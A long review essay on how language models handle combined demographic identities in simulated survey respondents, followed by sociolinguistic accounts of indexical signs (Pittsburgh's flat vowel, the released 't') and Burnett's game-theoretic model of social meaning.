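A raw win rate is hard to interpret, because the single-identity side gets two tries and random noise often hands it a close contest. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore built artificial cases from GPT-4o-mini's measured errors and the noise between repeated runs. When they made the errors add up perfectly, a single identity still won 40.3% of the time. When they made one identity disappear completely, which they call collapse, a single identity won 84.3%. They placed the real result between these two endpoints:

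collapse index = (78.4 − 40.3) ÷ (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

On this index, 0 means perfect addition and 1 means complete collapse. After calibration with each model's own noise, the index ranged from 0.83 to 0.95. "Collapse" here includes cases where the second identity has a little influence, because the contest cannot distinguish a very uneven mixture from a total loss of the second identity.

### What real groups do

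The additive prediction would be an unfair target if real people's opinions did not add up either. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore looked for the weights that best reproduce each real pair:

difference for A and B together ≈ α × difference for A + β × difference for B

If the effects of two identities add perfectly, each identity has a weight of 1. For real groups, the median weights were both 0.95, in line with the small interactions that multilevel models find in health data. A similar calculation on the language models' errors gave weights that added up to about 1, usually with most of the weight on one identity.

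That total is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of a model's error for any group is error it also makes for the average American. The weights have to add up to about 1 to reproduce this shared error once, however well the model combines identities. A fairer comparison runs the contest on group differences, for both people and the model. Addition won 44.4% of contests for real groups, compared with the 49.3% it would have won if groups of the same size were perfectly additive. For GPT-4o-mini, on the same groups and questions, addition won 9.3%, compared with 29.7% under perfect additivity.

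Real groups also became more distinctive with each added identity. After correction for sampling noise, the squared distance between their answers and the population's was 2.5 times as large for three identities as for one, or about 1.6 times as large in unsquared distance. This is compatible with the effects of the identities adding together, since three equal differences at right angles would triple the squared distance.

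A third identity added almost nothing to the simulations. The sum of all three errors came out best in only 7.8% to 10.0% of comparisons, against the 67.2% expected from a perfectly additive model. Telling GPT-4o-mini to integrate both identities or to reason step by step made no difference, and Claude Haiku 4.5 collapsed slightly more often with either instruction. The order of the attributes in the prompt also had little effect.

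### The identities that disappear

If a model has to drop one identity, it should keep the one that affects opinion more. The models did this in 53% to 58% of cases, compared with 50% to 52% by chance. Race and religion had the strongest influence on real opinion in these surveys, but they were also the identities that models most often dropped when they should have kept them. Models kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than its influence warranted and religion 5.0 points less often, while they kept gender 12.5 points more often. GPT-4o-mini dropped minority identities too often. It kept "Black" 19 points less often than warranted and "Jewish" 23 points less often, but it kept "White" 16 points more often.

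In Llama-3.1-8B, the neglect of race was just as strong before the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which suggests that it did not come from companies training their models to avoid sensitive subjects. A more limited test of Mistral-7B gave a similar result. The developers of the closed models have not released the untuned versions, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on them.

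Collapse turns out to cause little of the inaccuracy. For pairs of identities, on average 23.8% of GPT-4o-mini's simulated respondents would have had to change their answers to match the real group. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tried combining the model's own single-identity answers by addition instead:

estimate for A and B = answers for A + answers for B − answers for the population

The error was slightly worse, at 24.7%. When the same formula used real survey answers for the single groups, the error dropped to 6.2%. Most of the error therefore comes from how the model represents single groups, such as Black people or Republicans. A researcher who already has survey data on each group can estimate the combination much more accurately by addition than by asking GPT-4o-mini.

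All these data are American and in English, and nationality was not among the seven attributes. It is therefore unknown whether "Malaysian" would still affect a model's response if a prompt about the nurse also included "Muslim". The neglect of religion is a reason to worry that models would ignore "Muslim", but they might treat nationality quite differently from race or party.

### Do longer personas help?

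*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) gave two small open models personas built from up to eight attributes of each American respondent in the World Values Survey. Llama-2-13B picked the respondent's answer 36.6% of the time with the persona and 37.0% without it. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 39.8% and 39.1%. Random guessing would have scored 27.3%, so the models captured some general patterns in Americans' answers, but the personas did not consistently improve accuracy.

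Other results are more favourable. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which simulated answers became more realistic as personas gained attributes, and were much less realistic when personas contained only age, gender, race and political ideology. The choice of attributes probably explains part of the disagreement, because a statement about someone's values is often more closely related to a survey question than an extra census category is. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) also found that some combinations of attributes stayed stable while others failed, and that persona length could not explain the difference.

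Combining attributes also changes how models respond to users. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) gave four models accounts of emotional experiences, after describing the user with one of 315 combinations of age, gender and cultural region, some with attributes left blank. When the only attribute was an age of 55 or over, Llama-3-70B's replies explored the user's feelings much less (a drop of 0.667 on a scale from 0 to 2). Averaged over combinations with other attributes, the drop was 0.003. The effect of "female" on how much anger the model inferred changed from positive to negative, though both values were tiny. One would expect effects to shrink like this if a model attends to one identity at a time. But the study had no comparison data from real people with matching combinations, so the smaller effects might be closer to the truth.

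### Agreement with a person, or with the person's group

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, asked whether profiles help a model match individuals' answers. They took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and had seven models answer 55 of the survey's questions for each respondent, first with no information about the person and then with a profile. They measured agreement by correlating the model's answers with the respondent's across the questions. Profiles raised the average correlation for five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27.

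How much a profile raised a model's score depended heavily on the model's score without one. Llama-3.1-70B rose from 0.34 to 0.61. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.60 without a profile, when it gave the same answers for everybody, and fell to 0.55 with one. The best score with profiles was only 0.62. Because the score is a correlation across questions, a model can score high by predicting views that nearly everyone holds, such as that friends are important, without much information about the individual.

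Zhong and colleagues argue that the gains came from stereotyping. Their main evidence is the homogenisation rate:

homogenisation rate = share of people whose simulated answers are closer to their group's centre than their own answers are

The centre is the median answer to each question among people who share an attribute, such as a level of education. Replacing the model's answers with those of another randomly chosen member of the group gave a rate of about 50%. When the models were given profiles, the rate averaged 66% across them and reached 83% for Qwen2.5-72B.

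A predictor that knows only a person's groups should guess near the group average. Suppose answers in a group average 6 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2. Guessing 6 for everyone gives an average squared error of 4. Copying the answer of a random group member reproduces the variety of answers but doubles the error to 8. Under the formula, guessing 6 homogenises everyone who did not answer 6, even though it predicts better. A rate of 50% is therefore a sensible goal for a simulated population, but not for a model that has to guess one person's views from a profile.

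Few models guess the group's answer well, either. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with simple baseline predictors built from other people's survey answers, such as a table of the most common answers among people with the same attributes. On World Values Survey questions from 63 countries, with the country stated in the prompt, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline.

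Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real respondents in 28 European countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated at 0.59 with the answer expected from the person's profile, but at only 0.28 with the person's actual answer. The profile explained just 19.2% of the variance in real answers, so even an ideal predictor using the same information would reach a correlation of only about 0.44 (the square root of 0.192).

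This objection does not apply to some of Zhong and colleagues' evidence for stereotyping. Five of their seven models exaggerated the differences between groups, which a good predictor would not do. QwQ-32B exaggerated them most, to 1.8 times their actual size.

### Do conversations reveal the individual?

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profiles with conversations of up to five turns, in which a simulated user asked for advice on careers or investments. The homogenisation rate fell for every model, with the average dropping from 66% to 44%. They suggest that a compact list of attributes triggers a group stereotype more readily than the same facts spread through a conversation.

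The conversations probably did not give the models more information about the person, because GPT-5 had written the user's side of each one from the same profile, which did not include the respondent's actual values. For five of the seven models, agreement with the respondent was lower on both topics than when the models were given profiles. Other measures also conflict with the lower homogenisation rate. On average, answers moved closer to the group centres in five models and varied less within groups in six. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the test with 80 real conversations, answers from three of four models moved further from the group centres, but the test did not check whether they had moved towards the users' own views or away from them.

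Zhong and colleagues' results also cannot show what a country label does. According to the published template, profiles gave the person's continent rather than country, while conversations could name the country. One simulated user mentions working in Serbia, but the template would put only "Europe" in that user's profile.

### When the prompt names the country

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models the characteristics of 64,000 people in 64 countries, including their country, income and health, and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction. After adjusting for individual characteristics, the researchers compared each country's average with that of the United States. The real differences ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points, but the differences in the models' predictions were mostly between −0.5 and +0.5.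 People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were much more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the predicted differences for those countries were near or below zero.

The models also failed to combine country with income. Income affects life satisfaction more in less developed countries, but the models predicted almost the same effect everywhere. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this partly to training text that comes mostly from rich, well-connected countries. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

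A country label still has some effect. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 study in which adding one raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages in the European Social Survey from −0.03 to 0.52. Correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences between countries, so a model can have a high correlation if it puts countries in roughly the right order, even if it makes them far too similar.

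### Too uniform or too varied?

A common complaint is that models flatten identity groups, making their members sound alike. Lutz and colleagues found this in self-descriptions by simulated nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people, which were less varied than those of other groups. Interview formats and names reduced the problem. Yet Rennard and Xypolopoulos report that simulated groups disagree among themselves too much, and conclude that flattening happens between groups rather than within them. The studies measured different things:

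| Study | What the model produced | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rennard and Xypolopoulos | A split of 1,000 people | Variety of answers within a group | Too high |
| Zhong and colleagues | One answer per profile | Variety of answers within a group | Too low in six of seven models |
| Lutz and colleagues | A probability for each answer | Match with a group's real distribution | Two of five models worse than random answers |
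| Chen and colleagues | One answer, or a distribution | Share of variation that a group explains | Too high |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | One score per person | Differences between countries | Too low |

Within groups, the variety of answers seems to depend on the form of the request. A model that has to divide 1,000 people among several answers can put some in each. GPT-4o-mini also put 5.1% of people under "refused", compared with 0.7% in reality, and removing the refusals halved the excess variety. When a model has to give one answer, it tends to give the most likely one every time. Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9% of the probability on a single answer in 88% of cases. Even in Rennard and Xypolopoulos's experiments, answers were more concentrated when models played one person at a time. Their conclusion about flattening therefore holds for simulated distributions, but not for persona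 prompting in general.

This also affects how much variation a group appears to explain. Chen and colleagues found that political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in simulated answers. Part of such a gap can arise even if a model does not exaggerate group averages. In the earlier example of tradition scores, with a variance of 10 between countries and 90 within them, halving the standard deviation within countries would raise the between-country share of the variance from 10% to 31%.

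Suchecki and Florès avoided this distortion by dividing by the variance of real people's answers in both cases. The persona still accounted for 0.617 of that variance in Gemini's answers and 0.468 in GPT-5-mini's, compared with 0.192 in real ones, so the models do exaggerate its effect, though unevenly. Personal values accounted for over half of what was predictable in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, but only a third in people's. Country accounted for correspondingly less in the models' answers. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence. That may be why models exaggerate the effect of politics on political questions and understate the effect of living in Mexico on life satisfaction, where the wording of the question has no obvious link to the country.

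## How do people build identities out of signs?

A persona prompt states who somebody is, but people rarely state this to one another. The nurse in Singapore doesn't list her religion, birthplace and home language at the start of her post, but readers who know the region may guess some of them from the words she uses.

Such words are indexical signs, which point to a social meaning by association, as smoke points to fire. Some people in Pittsburgh pronounce "downtown" as "dahntahn". Both forms refer to the same streets, but "dahntahn" also suggests something about the speaker, and what it suggests has changed within living memory.

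### How a feature gains a social meaning

Americans call fizzy, sugary drinks "pop" or "soda", partly depending on where they grew up. Zhou and colleagues use "pop", which is common in the Midwest, as an example of an indexical sign. On Eckert's account of how signs develop, its history might go like this:

1. The word correlates with a group. Midwesterners say "pop" more than other Americans do, but those who have only ever lived among other Midwesterners have no reason to notice.
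2. People notice. A student from Ohio asks for a pop in New York, and a classmate remarks on it.
3. The word comes to stand for qualities that people ascribe to the group. If New Yorkers think of Midwesterners as friendly and plain, "pop" starts to sound friendly and plain.
4. Speakers use the word to claim those qualities. A politician from New York might order a pop at a county fair in Iowa. Other people might use the word to make fun of Midwesterners.

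The anthropologist Michael Silverstein called the general pattern indexical order. Once people notice and interpret an association, their interpretation can become the basis for another, so a meaning of order n can give rise to one of order n + 1. The word "pop" is a first-order index when it is evidence that a speaker comes from the Midwest. Americans' knowledge that Midwesterners say "pop" is itself part of culture, and meanings that build on it are of a higher order.

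In */aw/ Goes Dahntahn*, Johnstone (2007) traces these orders in Pittsburgh, where many people pronounce the vowel in "house" without the usual glide at the end, so it sounds like "hahs". This flat vowel is rare outside southwestern Pennsylvania and most common among working-class men there. In the close-knit immigrant neighbourhoods of the early 20th century, the vowel had no social meaning because everybody nearby spoke that way. People may instead have judged one another by how foreign they sounded.

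Later, as some of them moved up socially and met other kinds of speakers, they began to hear "hahs" as incorrect or working-class. Those who could vary the vowel used it less when they wanted to sound educated. Johnstone calls this the second order. In the 1960s Pittsburghers started listing local words and pronunciations, and the name "Pittsburghese" seems to date from 1967. By 2004 the dialect had appeared on mugs and T-shirts, and a talking doll spoke it. At this third order the vowel stands for the city, and people who don't normally use it can perform it. Johnstone recalls a performance of *The Magic Flute* in which the bird-catcher Papageno announced that the "Stillers" (the Steelers, the city's football team) were "playin' dahntahn", and the audience burst out laughing.

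Eckert attributes the last step in large part to distance. Locals associated the accent with the Polish working class, while people who had left the city or moved there from elsewhere associated it with Pittsburgh as a whole. Silverstein argues more generally, in *The dialectics of indexical semiosis*, that circulating talk about social life influences what signs mean in actual conversation.

If this history applied neatly to individuals, the oldest Pittsburghers would not notice the vowel, middle-aged ones would adjust it to the occasion without discussing it, and younger ones would be able to talk about it. Johnstone looked closely at three of the more than 100 people whom the project had interviewed:

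| Speaker | Born | Flat vowel in the interview | Opinion of "hahs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esther R. | 1917 | 100% | Can't hear how it differs from "house" |
| Dennis C. | 1951 | 62% | Sounds terrible, like people from the hills |
| Jason E. | 1987 | 57%, mostly because he spoke fast | Typical of Pittsburgh, but not how he talks |

Esther and Jason fit the expected pattern, but Dennis did not. He used the flat vowel about equally often whether or not the task made him self-conscious. When asked which version of "We bought a house" a Pittsburgher would say, he chose the standard one. He called the other version terrible, pronouncing "sounds" with the same flat vowel. A speaker at a meeting for unemployed veterans had once told him that nobody who talked Pittsburghese would get a company job in the city, and he still wasn't sure whether to believe it. Jason could perform the accent on request,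 though he got the vowel in "down" wrong four times before Johnstone said it for him.

In *Variation, meaning, and social change*, Eckert doubts that the orders are successive stages. A feature that nobody has noticed only correlates with a group of speakers. As soon as people notice it, they also have opinions about those speakers, so purely first-order signs hardly ever exist. Her example is Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, where Labov did his first study of this kind in 1963. Fishing families of English descent were reviving an old island pronunciation of the vowel in "right" while tourism threatened their control of the local economy. Among islanders, the vowel came to show where a person stood on the mainland's influence. Mainlanders had probably long found the pronunciation quaint, and probably still did during the islanders' dispute.

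### One sign with several meanings

Eckert uses the term "indexical field" for the set of related meanings that a sign can take on. Her main example is the released "t", which ends in an audible puff of air. She notes that British speakers commonly release a "t" at the end of a word, while Americans usually pronounce the "t" in the middle of a word like "water" as a quick tap. An American who releases a "t" therefore stands out a little.

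A released "t" is a careful pronunciation, so it can suggest precision or education. It is also forceful, so it can suggest anger, as when a parent says "Cut that out!" and enunciates every final consonant. Americans also associate it with schoolteachers and with the British, long stereotyped as superior and well educated.

Eckert's *The meaning of style* collects cases in which American speakers draw on different parts of this field. A group of high-school girls in California who cultivated a geek image released their "t"s as part of an intellectual way of talking. They didn't want to seem like obedient pupils, because they considered themselves smarter than their teachers. In an Orthodox Jewish community, where the sound suggested learning, boys and girls who had attended a yeshiva, a religious school, released more "t"s than those who had not, and boys did it when making a point in discussions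 of the Talmud.

Robert Podesva recorded a gay medical student, Heath, at work and at a barbecue with friends. Heath released more "t"s in the clinic, where he wanted to seem competent. At the barbecue he released fewer, but with much longer bursts of air, which Podesva interprets as a parody of fussy speech that suited the "bitchy diva" Heath liked to play for his friends. A program that only counted released "t"s would have found fewer at the barbecue and missed that he was using them for a different purpose.

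These are small studies, and the researchers interpreted each use after observing it. An indexical field with enough meanings could fit almost any result. Listening experiments are a better test, because the researcher can change one sound and ask strangers for their impressions. Kathryn Campbell-Kibler did this with "walking" and "walkin'". Listeners generally associated "walking" with education and intelligence, but their judgement also depended on who they thought was speaking. A southerner who said "walking" seemed pretentious, and a northerner who said "walkin'" seemed to be trying to sound folksy. So the sound has some meaning of its own, which listeners adjust to fit what else they believe about the speaker.

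### Putting signs together

Eckert describes the meaning of a single sign as underspecified. The released "t" has a range of possible meanings, which the signs around it narrow down. It sounds learned when combined with a Talmud student's vocabulary and prissy when combined with Heath's manner at the barbecue.

Sociolinguists use the French word *bricolage*, roughly "making things from whatever is to hand", for the way people combine existing signs to produce new meanings. Eckert's example is a businesswoman who wears a Mickey Mouse watch with her suit. The watch is associated with childhood and play, and next to the suit it suggests that she is livelier and more independent than her stodgy colleagues, which it couldn't suggest on a child's wrist. But she doesn't control how other people read the signs she chooses, and her colleagues may decide that she just looks silly.

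Qing Zhang found a more elaborate combination among young managers in Beijing. Those in foreign-owned companies sometimes pronounced syllables with a full tone, a feature of Mandarin in Hong Kong and Taiwan that managers in state-owned companies never used. Beijingers associate one local feature, an "r" sound at the end of syllables, with a male type called the "smooth operator", and another with the "alley saunterer", who hangs about the old lanes and achieves little. The men in foreign companies used a moderate amount of the "r" and avoided the saunterer's sound. Combined with the full tone, this made them sound cosmopolitan but still somewhat local. The women avoided both local features, since neither male type was of much use to them in business.

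People's style can change quickly when they change friends. Emma Moore followed a group of rebellious girls at a school in Bolton, in the north of England. Over a year, several of them moved into a wilder group, and their use of "were" in sentences such as "I were drunk" rose from 25% to 48%. It hardly changed among the girls who stayed in the original group. We can't tell from these figures whether the girls' speech followed their new friendships or helped to form them, and Eckert suspects both.

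People can do all this without planning their speech. Eckert remembers deliberately lowering the pitch of her voice as a young assistant professor so that people would take her more seriously. She probably raised it again at home, but over time parts of her professional manner spread to the rest of her life. A performance can become a habit, and the speaker may then be as unaware of it as Esther was of her vowels.

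### The same accent as courtesy and as mockery

Even a bundle of signs can mean opposite things on different occasions. Chun (2007), in *The Meaning of Mocking*, studied Asian American pupils at an American high school, some of whom could put on a "foreign speaker" accent. Zhou and colleagues cite two uses of this accent. A girl may use it to accommodate her immigrant parents when she talks to them, while two pupils at school may use it to make fun of immigrants. A pupil quoting somebody can accommodate and mock at the same time.

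*Speaking like Asian immigrants*, Chun's article on fluent English speakers of Korean and Filipino descent at a school in Texas, reports that accommodating immigrants and mocking them share linguistic features, so a listener can't tell from the accent alone which one a speaker is doing. Chun separates two levels of interpretation, frame and ideology. The frame is roughly what the participants think they are doing, such as helping or joking, and the ideology is the beliefs about immigrants and their English that the accent brings to mind. Some remarks remain ambiguous even with this distinction. A program that labelled speakers as immigrants based on the accent would mislabel all of these pupils whenever they used it.

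Some signs also work only if the speaker has lived the kind of life they imply. Zhou and colleagues quote a podcast generated by Google's NotebookLM in which one host mentions old films "your grandma might watch" and the other agrees that the acting was more dramatic then. Between two people, this exchange would build rapport through a shared memory. Here it falls flat because a language model has no grandmother and no such memory to share.

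### What a program can learn from talk about a culture

Zhou and colleagues use indexical order to argue that programs mining the web for cultural facts can collect only stereotypes. Before someone writes about a group's habit online, they have to notice it, connect it with the group and find it worth mentioning. The statement is therefore direct evidence of a higher-order association in the writer's mind, and only indirect evidence of what the group does. A reader of a traveller's post about culture shock may learn more about the traveller's expectations than about the hosts.

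Zhou and colleagues use "stereotype" in Labov's sense, to mean a feature that people openly discuss. Such a stereotype can be accurate and harmless, as "Midwesterners say 'pop'" is, so they don't dismiss the mined collections. They think higher-order associations remain useful because they developed from lower-order ones, but warn that they can persist after those have changed. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sport. That image comes from the immigrant workers of an industrial city, but many residents now work in health care or higher education.

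People also discuss dialect features selectively. A study of talk about Pittsburgh's dialect, on the website for PBS's *from sea to shining sea*, found that people favoured features that made them nostalgic or were easy to compare with speech where they now lived. Kiesling and Wisnosky mention a common belief that the flat vowel is dying out and that its speakers are older steelworkers. A program that mined such remarks would predict "hahs" from a retired steelworker but would have no particular basis for predicting it from Esther, even though she said it every time.

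The argument is strong for statements about groups but weaker for text in which people describe their own lives. If the nurse writes that she ate rice and a boiled egg at half past four, she isn't making a claim about Muslims or Malaysians. A program that gathered thousands of posts like hers might find a pattern that none of the writers had mentioned, much as Labov found class patterns by counting pronunciations. But it would need to know something about who the writers were, which brings back all the difficulties of labelling them, and it would still miss whatever they thought too dull to post. Zhou and colleagues suggest looking at comment threads, where researchers can see people enforce or contest a norm instead of summarising it for outsiders.

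Developers can also ask members of a community to check mined statements. This should catch plain errors, and an insider may add things that outsiders missed. But insiders can't reliably report habits they don't notice. If a developer asked the three Pittsburghers to judge the statement "People in Pittsburgh say 'hahs'", Esther would not notice the pronunciation it describes, so she would not agree. Dennis would probably say that people talk like that in the hills. Only Jason, who claims not to speak the dialect, would approve the statement, so a majority vote would reject it even though it is true.

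Members can also agree that something exists without agreeing on what it is. Most of the Korean Americans Cheng (2022) interviewed believed that "Korean American English" exists, but they disagreed about what it sounds like and where people speak it. A panel of such checkers might well accept that the variety exists but reject every description of it.

Direct questions can reveal more than mined remarks because they prompt people to mention things they would never have posted. INDICA asked about hundreds of everyday matters in India, but someone had to think of each question first. Recordings don't have that limit, so Johnstone's team could count Esther's vowels even if nobody in her neighbourhood had noticed them.

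### Nationality as something a sign can mean

A sign can convey nationality, and people can use that association to convey other things. Americans associate the released "t" with the British, and the geek girls in California drew on an American idea of what British people are like without claiming to be British. According to Zhang, the Beijing managers who used full tones wanted to sound international rather than imitate Hong Kong speech. A program that took either sign as evidence of where the speaker came from would be wrong, although the sign was useful because of its link with a place.

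People can also claim a nationality outright and have others dispute it. In *Homegirls*, Mendoza-Denton studied young Latinas in two rival gangs. The Norte girls were bilingual, English-speaking and Americanized, while the Sur girls spoke Spanish and looked to Mexico or elsewhere in Latin America. Language was one of several signs in this rivalry. Make-up was another, and the length of a girl's eyeliner showed how willing she was to fight.

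Zhou and colleagues quote an exchange between two of the students, Lupe and Patricia, who belonged to opposing gangs. Lupe asked Patricia in Spanish what she was looking at. Patricia told her, in English, not even to talk to her in Spanish, because Lupe's Spanish "ain't all that". The question might have been mere curiosity from a friend, but Patricia heard it from a rival as a claim to be authentically Mexican, and she rejected that claim by criticising Lupe's Spanish. The exchange would not have changed a database entry for either girl's nationality, but it reinforced the idea that speaking Spanish well is part of being Mexican, which Patricia didn't question even as she disputed Lupe's claim.

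The nurse can do similar things with smaller signs. If she calls the meal before dawn "sahur", the Malay word, a reader in Birmingham who says "sehri" may place her in Southeast Asia, while a Malay-speaking colleague on her ward might not notice the word. Malay speakers use it in both Malaysia and Singapore, so it doesn't show which of the two she is from. To come across as Malaysian in Singapore, she would need a more pointed sign, such as a remark that nobody on the island can cook the dish the way they do in Penang. She could play down being Malaysian by leaving the remark out. If she made it, her cousin could challenge how Malaysian she still is by replying that after so many years in Singapore she has forgotten what the dish tastes like.

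## Can the building of identity from signs be put into a formula?

When the nurse complains that nobody in Singapore can cook a dish the way they do in Penang, how Malaysian she sounds depends on the remark, what else she has written and what her readers already believed about her. The most developed attempt to express this kind of judgement mathematically is the social meaning game in *Sociolinguistic Interaction and Identity Construction* (Burnett, 2017). Burnett adapted it from game theory, the study of situations where each person's best choice depends on what others do.

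In a signalling game, a speaker who knows something chooses a message, and a listener tries to work out from it what the speaker knows. Both win if the listener gets it right. Linguists had already used such games to explain why "Mary ate some of the cookies" suggests that she left at least one. A speaker who knew that she had eaten them all would have said "all". In Burnett's version, the speaker wants to convey a persona rather than a fact.

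### How a social meaning game works

The game starts with a list of properties, some of which exclude each other. A social persona is a maximal consistent set of these properties, meaning that they are all compatible and adding any other property from the list would create a contradiction. *Game Theoretic Modelling for Social Meaning and Semantic Change* (Burnett and Smith, 2016) uses two pairs of opposites, competent/incompetent and friendly/aloof, which make four personae.

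Each variant (one of several ways of saying the same thing) then gets an indexical field, which here is a set of properties from the list. *Signalling Games, Sociolinguistic Variation, and the Construction of Style* uses the example of "working" (-ing) and "workin'" (-in'), where -ing indexes competent and aloof, and -in' indexes incompetent and friendly. A variant fits any persona that shares at least one property with its field.

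| Persona | Shares with -ing | Shares with -in' |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and friendly | Competent | Friendly |
| Competent and aloof | Both | Nothing |
| Incompetent and friendly | Nothing | Both |
| Incompetent and aloof | Aloof | Incompetent |

A sign fits a persona if they share even one property, so -ing can suit a friendly person as long as that person is also competent. This reflects Eckert's view that a sign has a range of possible meanings. It also means, oddly, that adding properties to a sign's field makes the sign less informative, because more personae fit it.

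Before hearing anything, the listener gives each persona a prior, the probability that the speaker has or is projecting it. The listener then hears a variant, drops the personae that don't fit and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. This is a simple case of Bayes' rule for updating beliefs:

P(persona | variant) = prior for the persona ÷ total prior for all personae that fit the variant

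If all four personae have a prior probability of 0.25, hearing either variant rules out one persona and leaves the other three at one third each. A speaker who wants to seem competent and friendly then has no reason to prefer -ing over -in', or the reverse.

Now suppose the listener expects the speaker to be competent and aloof, with a prior of 0.4, and gives each of the other personae 0.2. After -ing, the probability of competent and friendly is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. After -in' it is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 0.33. The speaker anticipates this and chooses by the following rule:

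chance of choosing a variant = P(wanted persona | variant)^α ÷ sum of the same quantity for all variants

Burnett's version takes logarithms first, but the result is the same. The exponent α measures how sensitive the speaker is to the difference between the variants. When α is 0, the speaker chooses each variant with equal probability, and as α grows, the speaker chooses the better variant more reliably.

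| | -ing | -in' |
|---|---|---|
| Persona ruled out | Incompetent and friendly (0.2) | Competent and aloof (0.4) |
| Probability of competent and friendly | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Speaker's choice at sensitivity 1 | 43% | 57% |
| Speaker's choice at sensitivity 6 | 15% | 85% |

The speaker prefers -in' because it rules out what the listener would otherwise be most likely to believe. A listener can also take the speaker's reasoning into account. With equal priors, such a listener who hears -ing gives the competent and aloof persona a probability of 50%, because a speaker with that persona would always say -ing, while speakers with the other two candidate personas would say it half the time.

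### Does the formula match how people talk?

Labov found that Barack Obama said -in' 72% of the time at a White House barbecue, 33% when he answered political questions afterwards, and 3% in a scripted convention speech. Burnett assumes that people at the barbecue were inclined to think Obama aloof, that the journalists were inclined to think him incompetent, and that he wanted to seem competent and friendly to both. With a sensitivity of 6, the game gives 69% for the barbecue and 31% for the questions. For the speech, where Burnett assumes he wanted to seem a stern leader (competent and aloof), it gives 0%.

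The match is close, but Burnett assumed the priors instead of measuring what the audiences believed. For a speaker who wants to seem competent and friendly, the predicted rate depends only on the sensitivity and on the priors of the two personae that the variants rule out. Burnett could therefore have chosen priors to fit almost any rate between 0% and 100%.

A study by Chantal Gratton is a somewhat harder test. Gratton interviewed Flynn, a non-binary person assigned female at birth, in two places. Flynn said -in' 56% of the time in a queer-friendly setting and 80% of the time in a public coffee shop. According to Gratton, Flynn expected strangers in the coffee shop to see a woman and used -in' to resist that. Burnett's game for this case has three pairs of properties: competent or incompetent, casual or delicate, and masculine or feminine. At a sensitivity of 10, it gives 50% for the queer-friendly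 setting and 79% for the coffee shop.

Neither variant's field includes gender in this game. The field of -ing is "competent" and "delicate", and the field of -in' is "incompetent" and "casual". The link to gender comes from the listener's priors, which associate delicate with feminine and casual with masculine. Burnett also tried simpler fields, with only "competent" for -ing and only "incompetent" for -in'. These predict that Flynn would say -ing every time, which is clearly wrong. So the game can provide evidence against a proposed field, which a sociolinguist's verbal description seldom can, though this test assumes that Flynn wanted to seem competent.

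The game was less accurate for Casey, a non-binary person assigned male at birth. It predicted that Casey would always say -ing in the coffee shop, but Casey did so 89% of the time. Later versions can allow for such exceptions by letting the speaker value several personae instead of aiming for one.

Priors can also explain why listeners disagree. Erez Levon played recordings of British men with raised or lowered pitch. Listeners with traditional views of men heard the higher-pitched voices as incompetent and unmasculine, while others heard them only as incompetent. Burnett gives raised pitch the same field for all listeners, containing just "incompetent", and assumes that traditional listeners consider incompetent, masculine people rare. In the model, traditional listeners who hear a raised pitch assign a 75% probability to the speaker being unmasculine, compared with 50% for the rest.

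There is independent evidence that people use personae to interpret speech. *Imprecise personae* describes an experiment in which listeners interpreted numbers, such as a price of $200, more exactly when the speaker came across as nerdy than when they seemed "chill". This supports the general idea of the game, but not its particular equations.

### Adding a second sign

Burnett's example has only one choice, but people build identities from many signs. We can extend it with a second sign, technical vocabulary, whose field contains only "competent". With equal priors, technical vocabulary alone gives each of the two competent personae a probability of one half, and -in' alone gives each of three personae a probability of one third. An engineer who says "I'm recalibratin' the ventilator" uses both signs, and the only persona that fits both is competent and friendly.

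The calculation multiplies the signs together:

P(persona | both signs) is proportional to prior × fit with first sign × fit with second sign

Each fit is 1 or 0. The formula treats the signs' meanings as fixed and independent, so -in' has the same fit whether it comes with technical terms, slang or a Texan accent. Eckert rejects both assumptions, because neighbouring signs help determine what a sign means. The engineer might sound like someone trying too hard to be folksy, as northerners who said "walkin'" did in Campbell-Kibler's experiment. Multiplying the fits can't produce that result, because another sign can rule out personae but can't restore one or add a property to the list.

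Priors can make up for some of this. Suppose a colleague of Eckert's businesswoman with the Mickey Mouse watch has known 100 people, of whom 60 were professional and 40 were playful, including ten who were both. Nineteen of the professional people were independent-minded, as were 19 of the playful people and nine of the ten who were both. If a suit indexes only "professional" and the watch only "playful", the probability that she is independent-minded is 32% given the suit alone, 48% given the watch alone, and 90% given both. The new meaning comes from the colleague's beliefs about people, since neither sign has changed. But somebody has to put those beliefs into the model, which requires knowing the answer in advance.

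Cohn-Gordon and Qing, in *Modeling "non-literal" social meaning*, drop the assumption of independence altogether. They replace the all-or-nothing fields with the probability with which people in a community expect a given kind of person to use a whole style. If friendly experts use technical terms in half their sentences and -in' in half, independence implies that a quarter of their sentences contain both. The true figure might be only 5%, because the mixture sounds wrong, and a probability for the whole style can capture that. But researchers must then estimate many more probabilities. For ten signs that are each present or absent, each persona needs ten probabilities if the signs are independent and 1,023 if they are not.

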